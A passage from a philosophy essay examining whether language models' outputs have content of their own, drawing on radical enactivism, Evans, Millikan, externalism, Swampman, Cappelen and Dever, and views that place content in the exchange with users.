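Grindrod objects that a model could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose expressions had no relation to anything in the world. He also thinks post-training contributes too little to the models' abilities to determine whether they have intentionality. This second point is weak, because a small contribution can still be decisive, as when a signature that takes seconds makes a contract that took months to draft binding. Developers also rely much more on reinforcement learning now than when he wrote. Supporters of REC can stay out of this dispute, since they don't think that a function in the brain gives people content either.

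Grindrod then turns to Gareth Evans's theory of names. Evans held that each name belongs to a naming practice, in which a community keeps a body of information about the thing named, some of which may be false. Producers can add to this information because they deal with the thing directly. Consumers use the name without dealing with the thing directly, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". On Grindrod's reading, consumers are still users of the name in the fullest sense. Canberra's residents, for example, are producers, and a schoolgirl in Oslo who has read about the city is a consumer.

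Grindrod argues that language models are also consumers, and never producers. He cites their flexible answers as evidence that they have taken in the relevant information. He also cites experiments in which researchers prompted earlier models, such as BERT and GPT-2, to identify what kind of thing a name stands for. Given "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, a system should classify Barbara as a person and the NHS as an organisation.

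Evans's theory suits the argument from REC quite well, because it explains how someone can say something true about Canberra by relying on other people's contact with the city. But Evans also required a speaker to show that she intended to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which thing she meant when several share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later events, such as how the conversation continues, could settle what was meant instead. This is plausible when a user asks a follow-up question, but less so when nobody replies.

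Ruth Millikan's theory of language requires even less of the speaker. On her account, words and grammatical forms survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. People keep using declarative sentences, for instance, because these tend to give hearers true beliefs. A new sentence inherits this function from the earlier uses it copies, whatever is in the speaker's mind. It has truth conditions because it performs this function by corresponding to a state of affairs, as a bee's dance corresponds to the presence of nectar. Grindrod argues that a model's words belong to the same line of copies as ours. The ant's trail doesn't belong to that line, because its shape isn't explained by what the words do for speakers and hearers.

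He then has to explain why a very simple program, which picks each word by looking only at the previous word, doesn't also qualify. He answers that a large model has picked up the factors that lead people to use a word, while the simple program's analysis is too shallow to capture them. This looks like a difference of degree, since the simple program's word counts also partly reflect what people use words for.

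Supporters of REC have a further reason to be cautious about Millikan. Myin and van den Herik would presumably treat the bee's dance like the vervets' alarm calls: it is specific to the nectar but doesn't specify anything about it. REC's supporters can therefore borrow from Evans more easily than from Millikan.

Grindrod's result is also narrower than the conclusion of the argument from REC. He thinks models may use words meaningfully, in a sense that isn't merely derived, even if they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. But he sets aside whether they are intelligent or conscious, and whether they perform speech acts such as asserting. A model could then use "Canberra" meaningfully as the city's name without having thought, or even claimed, that Canberra is the capital. This leaves a large gap between the two conclusions, because asserting is REC's standard example of an activity that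 involves content.

### Norms that leave patterns in text

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, explains meaning by social practice, as REC does. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that connects them only with other symbols. Gubelmann argues that this "symbol grounding problem" arises for natural language only if meaning consists in a mapping from words to things. He prefers a theory like Brandom's, on which a community's norms determine what people can do with an expression. English speakers can use "this is a dog" to make a claim, but not "tkr br drkg". These norms leave patterns in what people write, and Gubelmann thinks models can infer the norms from the patterns.

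Gubelmann responds to a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. An octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and then impersonates one of them. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus would give itself away when the other islander asked how to use sticks to fight off a bear, because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Gubelmann replies that it only needed to overhear more conversations between islanders who were experts at fighting bears. He adds that most people couldn't give good advice about bears either, and nobody doubts that they understand the language.

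Gubelmann also argues that if meaning required a mapping from words to things, text-trained models should be unable to do some linguistic tasks, yet they have kept succeeding at tasks that people thought were beyond them. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction, but less against their theory of meaning, because someone who holds that theory can accept that the octopus would give excellent advice and still deny that it meant anything by it.

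Inferring a norm is also different from being subject to it. A spectator could work out the rules of chess from a thousand recorded games without ever playing. Gubelmann himself notes that following a norm, rather than merely acting in accordance with it, requires being able to decide not to follow it, which in factual speech often means being able to lie. He leaves open whether language models understand meaning.

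According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), people use models within their linguistic practices, but the models don't participate, because participation requires experience, intentionality and accountability. Brandom's theory, on which Gubelmann relies, requires speakers who can give and ask for reasons and whom others can hold responsible. Someone who says Canberra is Australia's capital has to withdraw the claim if she accepts that the capital is Sydney. A model will often write what such a person would write. Gubelmann gives a good explanation of how it could learn to do so from text, but that doesn't show that the model has committed itself to anything.

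### Whether "Canberra" refers to Canberra

The model's answer can't be true unless "Canberra" refers to Canberra. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's isolation from the world does not prevent its words from referring. They imagine Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a sentence that falsely says Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel proved. Ants that happened to trace this sentence in the sand would say nothing, but when Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though what he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel.

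Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the word's history. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They take this idea from externalism, a view of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. In one of Putnam's examples, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to experts. The text a model learns from has the same kind of history, and its uses of "Canberra" go back to the naming of the city in 1913.

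For Mandelkern and Linzen, the central question is whether a model belongs to the speech community. They think its ordinary-looking conversation counts in favour of membership, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. A speaker may also need to intend to use words as her community does. They argue that any such intention must be very light and implicit, since small children can refer to things, and they leave open whether models could have it. Like Grindrod, they make a claim about words, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

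They end with Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen. They expect most people to agree that he could join the speech community and refer to Peano. The example challenges the view that reference requires perceiving things, but it is a weaker objection to the view that content requires a basic mind, because Izzy is a living human being and a language model is not.

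Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply from the opposite tradition, internalism, which explains meaning by structures in the speaker's mind. They object that the externalist argument covers only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". The history of "democracy", for example, doesn't lead back to an object someone once named. "Here" picks out the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is. They also deny that words refer by themselves. People refer by using words with communicative intentions, and a model doesn't acquire such intentions by predicting how someone who has them would write.

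The Australian example uses a name, "Canberra", and names are among the words externalism explains best. A supporter of REC couldn't accept Baggio and Murphy's alternative anyway, since it relies on the inner structures she rejects. But she must take their point about intentions seriously. Myin and van den Herik's reasoning about the woman walking to the theatre implies that a model could mean to tell the user something only if its other behavior made that a sensible description. One correct answer isn't enough to show this.

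Baggio and Murphy nevertheless want to keep the practice of judging outputs true or false. They say nobody could do this for a model's biography of Peano if "Peano" in the text had nothing to do with him. They propose that a model's text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it, even though the model can't refer. A model's summary of research on electrons is then about electrons, and readers can check it. This preserves the judging that the argument from REC relies on, but it appeals to what the words mean in human language, so the content could still belong to people's use of the words.

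### Practices without reference

Wallis's view is closest to the claim that practices shape the models. By practices he means established ways of doing things, such as building a house or catching a bus, and he thinks the models have captured these instead of forming symbols for things. He illustrates the idea with an interview from early Soviet psychology, in which researchers asked an illiterate peasant to group a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. When they suggested that the log was the odd one out, the peasant kept it in, because you can't build anything without wood. Wallis thinks the peasant had the activity of building in mind, not a category of tools.

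Wallis also adapts Wittgenstein's example of a child who learns to fetch a block or a slab when a builder calls for one. After helping with enough towers, the child may bring a pyramid after the third block, simply because a pyramid came next in earlier towers. She can do this without having thoughts about blocks or about what the builder has in mind. Wallis proposes that language models do something similar with sequences of practices, and that this is why their ability to continue a text is so useful.

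If Wallis is right, practices have shaped the models. But his example is a problem for the rest of the argument, because the child in it does not yet have a notion of things that words name. She can bring the wrong brick, but she has not yet said anything false, so her fetching involves no content by REC's definition. If models resemble her, they have learned practices without acquiring content. In Wallis's account, reference comes later, when learning to use words teaches people to think of the world as made up of things.

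The comparison also has a gap, because the child remembers her own lifting and carrying, whereas a text-trained model has only what other people wrote, often about lifting and carrying. Wallis accepts that the models lack something here, and he attributes the suggestion that people put glue on pizza to the models' never having tasted glue. In earlier work he proposed that what language models do is convince people. A convincing answer can be false, and a system that has learned only to convince has not learned the part of the practice that makes truth matter.

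### Which of the four conditions the argument meets

The argument easily meets the condition that a truth-telling practice already exists, since people had such practices long before language models. It also meets the condition that people can judge the act correct or incorrect in its setting, if producing an answer counts as an act. Whether it counts depends on how strictly REC ties activities to organisms.

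Reflexivity is harder to judge. The training text contains a lot of discussion about what people say, and a model can respond to "Are you sure?" or explain that a capital needn't be the largest city. That is enough if only the practice has to be reflexive. But if each participant has to be able to question and correct claims, the argument doesn't show that a model can do this rather than just reproduce the words people use when they do it.

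The argument leaves the condition about learning history unmet, at least for a model trained only on text. Such a model's learning history begins with random parameters, whereas a child begins by reaching for things, following people's gaze and noticing when they frown. The argument can succeed only if there are other ways than the child's to become someone who makes claims. Evans, Millikan and the externalists offer little help with this, because Grindrod, like Mandelkern and Linzen, relies on the history of words, while this condition concerns the history of the speaker.

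## The case that lacking a basic mind disqualifies a model

A child and a text-trained model can both answer "Canberra", but only the child had basic abilities before she learned any words. Someone who accepts REC can argue that this difference is decisive, because content-involving abilities are basic abilities that social learning has restructured. On this argument, a text-trained model had no basic abilities to restructure, so nothing it does with words involves content of its own. This section assumes that such a model lacks a basic mind, though that is open to dispute.

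### Restructured abilities

Memory illustrates this restructuring. Myin and van den Herik describe an animal that once saw a dog storm out from behind a tree. When the animal comes near the tree again, it may partly relive the scene, but without specifying when or where it happened. A woman who has learned to tell stories about her past can relive a similar scene and place it last Friday, on a walk after dinner. She can also ask whether it was really the neighbour's dog. Her remembering now involves content, since she may be wrong about the day or the dog. She has learned to do something new with a kind of remembering she shares with the animal, rather than acquiring a second memory that attaches dates to the first.

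Myin and van den Herik write that "the two storeys belong to the story, not to the mind". Philosophers need two kinds of explanation because they can explain the animal's remembering without mentioning truth but can't explain the woman's claim about Friday that way. The woman herself has only one set of abilities, some of which learning has changed.

If this is right, a language model can't have a person's capacity for language without the capacities for perception and movement, because in REC language isn't a separate layer that could exist by itself. When a model writes "The neighbour's dog ran at me last Friday", it isn't exercising the verbal part of the woman's ability, because her ability has no separable verbal part. She learned to put her remembering into words, and the model had no such remembering to start from.

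A chess player who checkmates her opponent and a toddler who copies her movements without understanding the game may look alike to a casual observer. Myin and van den Herik call the difference between them contextual and historical, and deny that it is due to the player having representations of chess in her head that the toddler lacks. The player and the toddler interact differently with their surroundings, in different normative contexts, and they came to those contexts in different ways. Someone who wants to disqualify language models can argue that a model is like the toddler, because it has learned to produce the words speakers use but lacks the history that makes producing them an assertion.

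The comparison is less damaging to models than it looks, because the toddler lacks both a history of learning chess among other players and the ability to play. She would have made the same movement if the opponent's king had stood one square to the left. By contrast, a current model that has answered "Canberra" can usually deal with the objection that Sydney is larger. Testing whether the history itself matters requires cases in which the skill is present and the history is missing.

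### Requirement or route

People come to make assertions by restructuring their basic abilities, but it doesn't follow that this is the only way. Children usually totter for months before they can run, but running doesn't require this, since a foal runs within a day of its birth. Being a banknote, however, does require a particular history. Even a perfect copy is a forgery, because a note counts as money partly because of who printed it. The restructuring may be only how humans come to assert, as tottering is how children come to run, or it may be a requirement, as the right printer is for a banknote. If it is a requirement, a model without that history asserts nothing, however well it handles objections.

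Several passages in Myin and van den Herik suggest that content requires a basic mind. They write that content arises "only when socially interacting individuals with basic abilities" take up certain communicative practices, and they describe content as rooted in competence. Most importantly, they note that history constitutes the content of a judgement. This makes content more like a banknote, which must have the right history to be genuine, than like running, which doesn't depend on the runner's history in that way.

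Other passages fit better with the view that a basic mind is one route to content, not a requirement for it. Hutto and Myin set out to explain how special practices arose in human evolution and how children master them. They propose that content-involving cognition "could have arisen" in this way. Explaining how something could have arisen doesn't rule out other ways. For example, showing how writing could have grown out of accounting tokens in Mesopotamia doesn't show that the Maya needed accounting tokens.

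Myin and van den Herik are open to truth-telling practices in other animals, but this supports the route reading less than it might seem to. Vervets and crows already have basic minds, so a defender of REC could accept that they can join a truth-telling practice and still exclude anything without a basic mind. At most, this openness shows that Myin and van den Herik don't settle by definition who can have such practices.

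In *Demystifying Davidson*, Hutto and Satne (2017) discuss another, intermediate reading in connection with the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson held that only someone who has mastered a language can have thoughts that are true or false. One of his interpreters, Christian Barth, takes this as a claim about any thinker, so that we can't conceive of a subject that has thoughts but no language. Another, Robert Sinclair, considers Davidson's principle of charity, which says that we must assume other speakers are mostly right in order to understand them. Sinclair takes this to be a necessity for creatures like us, with our evolutionary history and senses. Hutto and Satne think that Sinclair sometimes makes Davidson too much of an empiricist, but they agree that Davidson was a naturalist of sorts.

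REC's claims about basic minds could be necessary in Sinclair's sense. On this reading, a human being who could not look, reach or respond to other people would never learn to assert anything. That may well be true, but it leaves open what a system of another kind would need, so for language models the intermediate reading has the same result as the route reading. But Hutto and Satne also quote Davidson as saying that he had never confused how people actually understand a speaker with what such understanding requires, and that he had worked on what it requires. If Hutto and Myin's question about content is like Davidson's, an account of the human route would not answer it.

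On balance, the wording favours the view that content requires a basic mind, mainly because of the statement that history constitutes content. But the arguments in these works support only the weaker claim that a basic mind is one route to content. Myin and van den Herik were answering critics who thought that REC split the human mind in two or cut people off from animals. Everything under discussion had a basic mind, so they didn't need to show that content couldn't arise without one. Anyone who uses REC to disqualify language models has to show that.

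### Whether a chess program checkmates

In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a mate in one move against the program Deep Fritz, and people described the program as having checkmated him. Deep Fritz had no infancy and no basic mind, so the case tests whether doing something within a human practice, such as checkmating an opponent, requires the history that humans have.

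Someone who treats the history as a requirement for every such activity has to say that Deep Fritz did not checkmate anybody. They might instead credit the operator, who moved the pieces, or the programmers, who used the program as a tool. We likewise say that a crane driver lifted a beam he could never lift by hand. But the crane driver decides where the beam goes, whereas the program selected the mating move. It is strange to credit a checkmate to people who neither chose the move nor played well enough to reach the position against such an opponent.

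REC can accept the checkmate more easily. According to Myin and van den Herik, a move is a checkmate because it is part of a particular normative practice. They say that animals can't checkmate or take out a mortgage because animals have no practice of playing chess or lending money. They don't mention childhood in this explanation. A company can also take out a mortgage without ever having been a child, though it has to sign through people who were once children.

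"Checkmate" is arguably ambiguous. By the rules, it is just a position in which the king is under attack and no legal move can save it. If the toddler happened to push the right piece to the right square in a real game, the king would be mated in this sense. When Myin and van den Herik say that the player checkmates her opponent, they must mean something more, which includes playing the game. Deep Fritz also did more than the toddler. It selected its moves according to how they affected its chances of winning, and it would have selected different ones if Kramnik had defended differently.

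If a program without a basic mind can checkmate, defenders of REC need to explain why it can't also make assertions. Myin and van den Herik provide a reason in a footnote, though they wrote it to avoid saying that every practice with rules brings a difference in kind. They distinguish content-involving practices from practices such as chess by their reflexivity. Someone could checkmate an opponent without being able to discuss whether the move was legal, but making claims requires that kind of ability. Defenders of REC can therefore consistently accept that Deep Fritz can checkmate and deny that it could assert anything.

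This answer rules out Deep Fritz, but it makes a system's history matter less. On this account, the chess program fails to assert because it lacks a skill, regardless of why it lacks it. A language model can at least produce the sentences people use to question and correct claims. To exclude the model, a supporter of REC would have to show that this falls short of reflexivity. If their only reason is that true reflexivity has to grow out of basic abilities, they are assuming the requirement they set out to support.

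A supporter of the requirement could instead argue that assertion differs from chess. The rules of chess settle everything that matters within the game, so DeepMind's program AlphaZero could learn to play in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself. A program could not learn what the capital of Australia is that way. A speaker therefore needs some contact with the world beyond the practice, and human beings get it through their basic abilities.

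This is a better reason for the requirement than anything in the wording of the texts. But if basic abilities matter because they provide contact with the world, anything else that provided it might do as well. A supporter of the requirement would have to explain why other people's reports about Canberra are enough for the schoolgirl in Oslo but not for a model. The natural explanation is that she understands the reports because she has dealt with towns, governments and people herself. That is plausible, but it explains an ability she has now, and one could in principle check whether a model has it too.

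### A speaker with no past

A duplicate of a competent speaker would have the speaker's present skill but none of the history behind it. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him, and by coincidence turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, called Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and goes home. If a friend asked for the capital of Australia, Swampman would reply "Canberra", and he could explain why it isn't Sydney.

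Davidson thought that Swampman meant nothing by what he said. Many philosophers find that hard to believe and use the case against theories that tie content to evolution and learning. As *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains, such theories require the structures that produce contentful states to exist today because of a process that gave them their functions, such as natural selection. Swampman's structures exist because of a lightning strike. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so according to these theories he has no contentful states.

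If REC makes history a requirement, it must also exclude Swampman. Hutto and Myin explain Ur-intentionality by biological function, using a version of the evolutionary theories that leaves out content. When Swampman reaches for a glass of water, his arm moves as Davidson's would have, but no ancestor of his ever reached for anything. This reading therefore implies that he makes no claims about the glass and that his reaching isn't even directed at it. Nobody could detect this from his behaviour or his brain.

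Supporters of the requirement can accept that Swampman lacks content at first, even though examining him wouldn't reveal it. Nobody can detect a perfect forgery by examining it either, and such an unlikely coincidence is no guide to ordinary cases. They can also say that Swampman will acquire a history of his own. He will burn his hand on a stove and become more careful, and his friends will correct his mistakes. After some months he will have a history, and perhaps content with it. Supporters would then have to say how much history is enough, but they face the same question about children.

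The route reading allows Swampman to make assertions from his first sentence, provided English speakers around him can question what he says. Most people will find this more natural, but REC's supporters would then have to reinterpret the statement that history constitutes content, perhaps as a remark about how people come to make judgements. If they kept Hutto and Myin's account of Ur-intentionality, Swampman could truly say that the glass is on the table, yet his hand, reaching for it, would not be directed at anything. To avoid this odd result, they would also have to loosen the account of basic minds, so that present abilities could be enough for directedness.

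They could not avoid these problems by saying that Swampman's brain carries the content in place of a history. Myin and van den Herik accept that a person's past probably leaves traces in her body and brain, but refuse to identify her intention with these traces. A supporter of the route reading can say instead that the traces give Swampman his abilities, and that the content belongs to what he does with them in conversation. This reply is consistent with REC and would apply equally to a model's parameters.

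However, Swampman is a poor stand-in for a language model, because he has a living body and no past, and the reverse is true of a model. When Swampman first replies "Canberra", the word fits the city by accident, whereas the model's reply depends on what people wrote about the city. Someone who denies that Swampman has content because nothing connects his words with the world can't use the same reason against a model. She also has to claim that the connection must begin with basic abilities, and the Swampman case doesn't support that claim. Someone who grants that Swampman makes assertions may do so because he is alive and can see the glass, and may still deny that a model makes them.

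### Cappelen and Dever on what models lack

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. Much of their book is about what they call the Game of Lacks, the pattern of arguing that a model can't have some mental feature because it lacks something necessary for it. Their first example is an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who hold that only something others can sanction can make assertions, and that others can't sanction a language model because nothing is good or bad for it. The argument that a model can't have content because it lacks a basic mind has the same form.

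One of Cappelen and Dever's replies is that models don't need what they are said to lack. They accept that a bare denial is not enough, so they look for known cases, mainly among humans, of the ability without the alleged condition. People differ enormously in their senses, their bodies and their interest in company. If even one person can talk without meeting a proposed condition, the condition is suspect. Cappelen and Dever apply this reasoning to Bender and Koller's claim that learning a language depends on joint attention, which means being aware of what another person is attending to. They suggest that this may be a condition on how people normally learn human languages. They never said that models learn or use language as people do, so they don't think the condition rules out counting models as non-human communicators. Their objection in effect uses the route reading.

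Cappelen and Dever also imagine a man who proves theorems by watching his audience. He continues the line he is drawing when the listeners' eyes light up, much as the horse Clever Hans, who could not add, stopped tapping his hoof when his trainer's posture changed. But if the man can prove lemmas this way and then use them to prove further theorems, Cappelen and Dever think that at some point he is a mathematician. The example makes it plausible that a very odd method can amount to a familiar ability. It is less helpful on whether one must start with a basic mind, because the man already has eyes, hands and presumably an ordinary childhood behind him.

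Cappelen and Dever also reply that the model has what it supposedly lacks, but in an unfamiliar form. Training keeps or changes a model's parameters according to how well they score, similar to how natural selection keeps or eliminates traits. They conclude that if evolution can give a heart the aim of circulating blood, training can give a model aims. They call any view that allows the first but not the second "unacceptably anthropocentric". This argument should interest Hutto and Myin, who also rely on selection to explain directedness. But pretraining scores a model on matching text, and selecting for that is not the same as selecting for something else.

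Cappelen and Dever answer that most of the training text comes from people who were trying to write the truth, and that the model inherits truth as its aim from their intentions. This inference seems too quick, because a forger who practised on honest people's letters would owe a great deal to their honesty without aiming to be honest himself.

Cappelen and Dever's favourite reply starts from the observation that ChatGPT answers our questions and tells us things, such as that Paris is the capital of France. If telling people things requires some further feature, they say, that is a reason to think that ChatGPT has the feature. Suppose, by analogy, that the police have good evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that the killer must have had a gun and Smith has none. If the only support for the objection is that most people in the area don't own guns, the police should conclude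 that Smith has one. Cappelen and Dever are far more confident of their observation about ChatGPT than of any philosophical theory, including their own. By this reasoning, if assertion did require a basic mind, a model would have one.

A supporter of REC has a fairly good answer to the appeal to human variety. Some speakers are blind, deaf or paralysed, and some avoid other people as far as they can, but all of them had some basic abilities before they had words. Cappelen and Dever mention gods, angels and ghosts as possible speakers without bodies like ours, but leave open how seriously to take such cases. So they have no uncontroversial example of a speaker who never had a basic mind. But the fact that all human beings share a feature doesn't show that speakers need it. Every speaker anyone had met before language models also had a heartbeat, and nobody concludes that assertion requires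 one.

A supporter of REC can also reject the distinction between how one learns a language and what it takes to use one. If content belongs to an activity together with its setting and its past, the learning is part of what makes the use contentful. This is the right reply if history is a requirement. It won't persuade Cappelen and Dever, who would ask for an argument that the past is part of the activity. Myin and van den Herik state that it is, without arguing for it at length.

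The best reply for a supporter of REC is that people can describe something in a certain way without explaining anything about it. Myin and van den Herik regard talk of a vervet's incorrect signals this way, and a supporter of REC can raise the same doubt about a model. Everyone agrees that people describe ChatGPT as telling them things. The supporter can ask whether saying that the model made a claim helps explain what it does, or whether we could explain its behaviour just as well without mentioning truth. The fact that millions of users talk as if the model made claims doesn't answer this question.

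But this reply also has little to do with whether the model has a basic mind. Vervets have full basic minds, and Myin and van den Herik still deny that their calls have content, because of what vervets can't do with them. If a model can't do these things either, that alone excludes it, and its lack of a childhood is irrelevant. If a model could do them, a supporter of the requirement would have to name something about its behaviour that the missing childhood explains.

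## The case that the content belongs to the exchange, not the model

A user who asks for the capital of Australia and reads "Canberra" has learned something true. Many philosophers accept this but deny that the model has thought or claimed anything. On their view, the answer is true because people can ask for it, read it and rely on it, much as a road sign can be wrong about the distance to the next town because drivers go by it. This "exchange view" appeals to people who can't believe either that a chatbot's answers are meaningless or that the chatbot has opinions.

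### What REC adds to the view

REC seems to support the exchange view. Myin and van den Herik located the content of the designer's sketch of a chair in her act of answering a friend's question, not in the lines on the paper. A defender of the exchange view can similarly locate the content in what the user does. The user is trying to find out which city is the capital, and she can get this wrong. She uses the model as she might use an atlas, so REC gives us no reason to treat the model as a second thinker.

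Words can be useful in this way even when nobody meant anything by them. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, imagines someone absent-mindedly scribbling "It's raining" on a piece of paper, and a passer-by who reads it as news about the weather and acts on it. The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to recognise her intention, so on his theory the scribbler meant nothing. Proponents of REC could agree, since they say the same about the designer's doodling. But the passer-by, unlike the scribbler, is using the words to learn about the weather, and he can be wrong about it.

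However, although REC explains how people's use of an output can be true or false, it doesn't show that the model has no part in this. When the friend asked about the chair, two people took part, and nobody would say the content was all the friend's. Defenders of the exchange view therefore need a further premise about what models lack. They disagree about this premise and about whether the content comes from the people who wrote the training text, the people who read the output, or the conversation itself.

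### Content from the writers

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses. They call their version "bibliotechnism". Unlike a librarian, a library has no beliefs and only passes on what its authors wrote. If models are like libraries, the meaning of what they write has to come from what people wrote.

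Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic from derivative meaning, and stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have basic meaning. The printed copies have derivative meaning, because a causal chain links them to what she wrote. Nobody has to supervise the copying. If a page falls out of the book and a malfunctioning photocopier copies it by accident, the copy still means that Shakespeare was born in 1564.

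Models also write new sentences, which a photocopier can't do. Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem through two simpler programs. One picks single words at random from human texts. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald say the string as a whole means nothing, because the program has not passed on whatever holds a sentence together. The other program takes a complete sentence and swaps the names in it, so it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". They count this as meaningful but false, even if nobody had considered it before.

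The second program succeeds because it preserves the grammar of the sentence it was given. By Lederman and Mahowald's rough test, a program's output depends on human text in this way if it would reliably have a given feature when the human text has it and reliably lack that feature when the human text lacks it. They argue that much of what language models write is new but still gets its meaning from human text in this way.

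This explains how a model could write something new and false without being its author. But supporters of REC would object that it puts content in the marks on the page. On this account, the accidental photocopy already has content about Shakespeare while it lies unread in the tray. Myin and van den Herik would instead look for someone using it.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* gives people's interpretation a larger role. It describes models as epistemic parasites, a phrase it takes from Stevan Harnad, because they live off connections between words and things that human beings have already made. The paper compares two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, which gives her a set of propositions $P_{\text{human}}(h)$, where $h$ stands for her question and what she already knows. Or she can prompt a model and interpret its output,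 which gives her $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$. The model has answered soundly if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

This means she could have got everything in the model's answer from the texts. Suppose she asks what plants need for photosynthesis. "Light and carbon dioxide" is sound, although it leaves out water, but "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because it adds soil. The paper counts any proposition outside the human set as a hallucination, even if it is true.

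In both cases a human does the interpreting, and the model's part ends when it outputs a string of tokens. But the paper assumes this in its diagram, so the diagram can't be evidence for it. Someone who thinks models interpret text would draw the diagram differently.

### Content from the readers

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, give readers a larger role, though Froese has since changed his view. They compare a language to a glove that speakers have shaped and every new speaker puts on. When a model writes, the glove moves with no hand inside. They describe words as "mere letters and sounds" until a reader or listener interprets them. A model can recombine familiar phrases into something like a collage, and readers fill in the missing context.

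Durt and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's experiences during the Covid pandemic. The output was a first-person account of feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Anyone can understand this answer and sympathise with it, but it didn't describe a real person's anxiety. Durt and colleagues conclude that we should distinguish understanding what a text means from understanding it as something an author is telling us.

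The example works well for first-person reports, but less well for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", which would be true whoever said it. A defender needs a different argument to show that the model isn't telling us this either.

In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) find such a reason in the original branch of enactivism. On this account, when two people talk, each brings her own needs and norms, and together they produce something that neither controls. A model has no needs or norms of its own, so it can't be a partner in this sense. Cuffari and colleagues describe models as human language use that people have moved out of their bodies and into a machine. One person can also do this, for instance by training an assistant on her old emails so that it writes like her. They call conversation with a model "susceptive sense-making", in which only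 the human takes up the meaning and carries it forward.

Cuffari and colleagues compare conversing with a model to reading a novel. Readers often feel that a narrator is guiding them, and they are in fact following an author's choices. A model's text has no particular author, so Cuffari and colleagues suggest that the user has more interpreting to do, even when the conversation feels effortless. They cite a study of early ChatGPT users by Marlou Rasenberg and colleagues. Some users began by writing that what followed was not a task, or that they would send the necessary files, but ChatGPT immediately produced a long answer anyway, and the users had to find ways to prevent this.

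These findings show that users had to do a lot of work with an early chatbot. They don't show that users do all of it, any more than a parent's efforts in a conversation with a toddler show that the toddler contributes nothing. Cuffari and colleagues think models lack autonomy, and so conclude that the human alone carries the meaning. The premise about autonomy belongs to the theory of sense-making, which Hutto and Myin reject, so a supporter of REC can't use it to show that users do all the work.

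Responsibility for a claim is also hard to assign if the claim's meaning comes from its readers. *A Categorical Analysis* assigns responsibility to the people who design, operate and use the system, and says that a user who interprets an output bears whatever responsibility goes with the claim. The difficulty appears in one of its own examples, in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereaved travellers and a tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. The passenger had read the answer correctly, and it counted as the airline's statement because the airline had provided the chatbot to answer customers. The exchange view can accommodate this, since companies also make statements through forms and signs, but then the meaning can't come from the reader alone.

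Leighton gives models a larger part. He compares their outputs to maps, which have content because people use, check and correct them. If someone says that a train will arrive at three and there is no train by a quarter past, people should stop relying on the statement and find out what went wrong. For Leighton, the statement is about the train because people hold it to standards like this. He thinks that models participate in such practices, because they respond to challenges and corrections, but that they don't own the norms, in that they don't treat what they write as commitments for which others can hold them to account. This gives supporters of REC a better premise than models' lack of autonomy, because it concerns what a participant can do with a claim. But it makes the exchange view depend on whether models could learn to treat what they write as commitments of this kind.

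### Content from the conversation

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that truth and meaning emerge between a model and whoever is talking to it. They start from Brandom's theory and add a consensus theory of truth, on which truth depends on the standards language users hold one another to rather than on whether sentences match the world. They think that for a chatbot, these standards come from human feedback.

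In post-training, developers fit a scoring function $r_\theta$ to people's choices between pairs of responses by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If both responses get the same score, this pair contributes about 0.69 to the error. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the pair contributes about 0.13. Arai and Tsugawa interpret a low rating as a sanction, like the disapproval with which a community enforces its norms.

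But the formula contains only people's preferences. If they consistently preferred "Sydney", "Sydney" would score higher. Arai and Tsugawa accept something similar about training data. They say that if developers replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the text, the model would probably come to believe it. They conclude that models say nothing about how the world is.

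REC's supporters can't agree with Arai and Tsugawa on this point. On Myin and van den Herik's account, people who assess claims understand that everyone might be mistaken, so Canberra would still be the capital no matter how many raters preferred Sydney. Arai and Tsugawa also attribute more to the model than other defenders of the exchange view do. They treat the output "P is true" as expressing the model's own commitment to P, but take no position on whether the model has psychological states.

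### New names for new things

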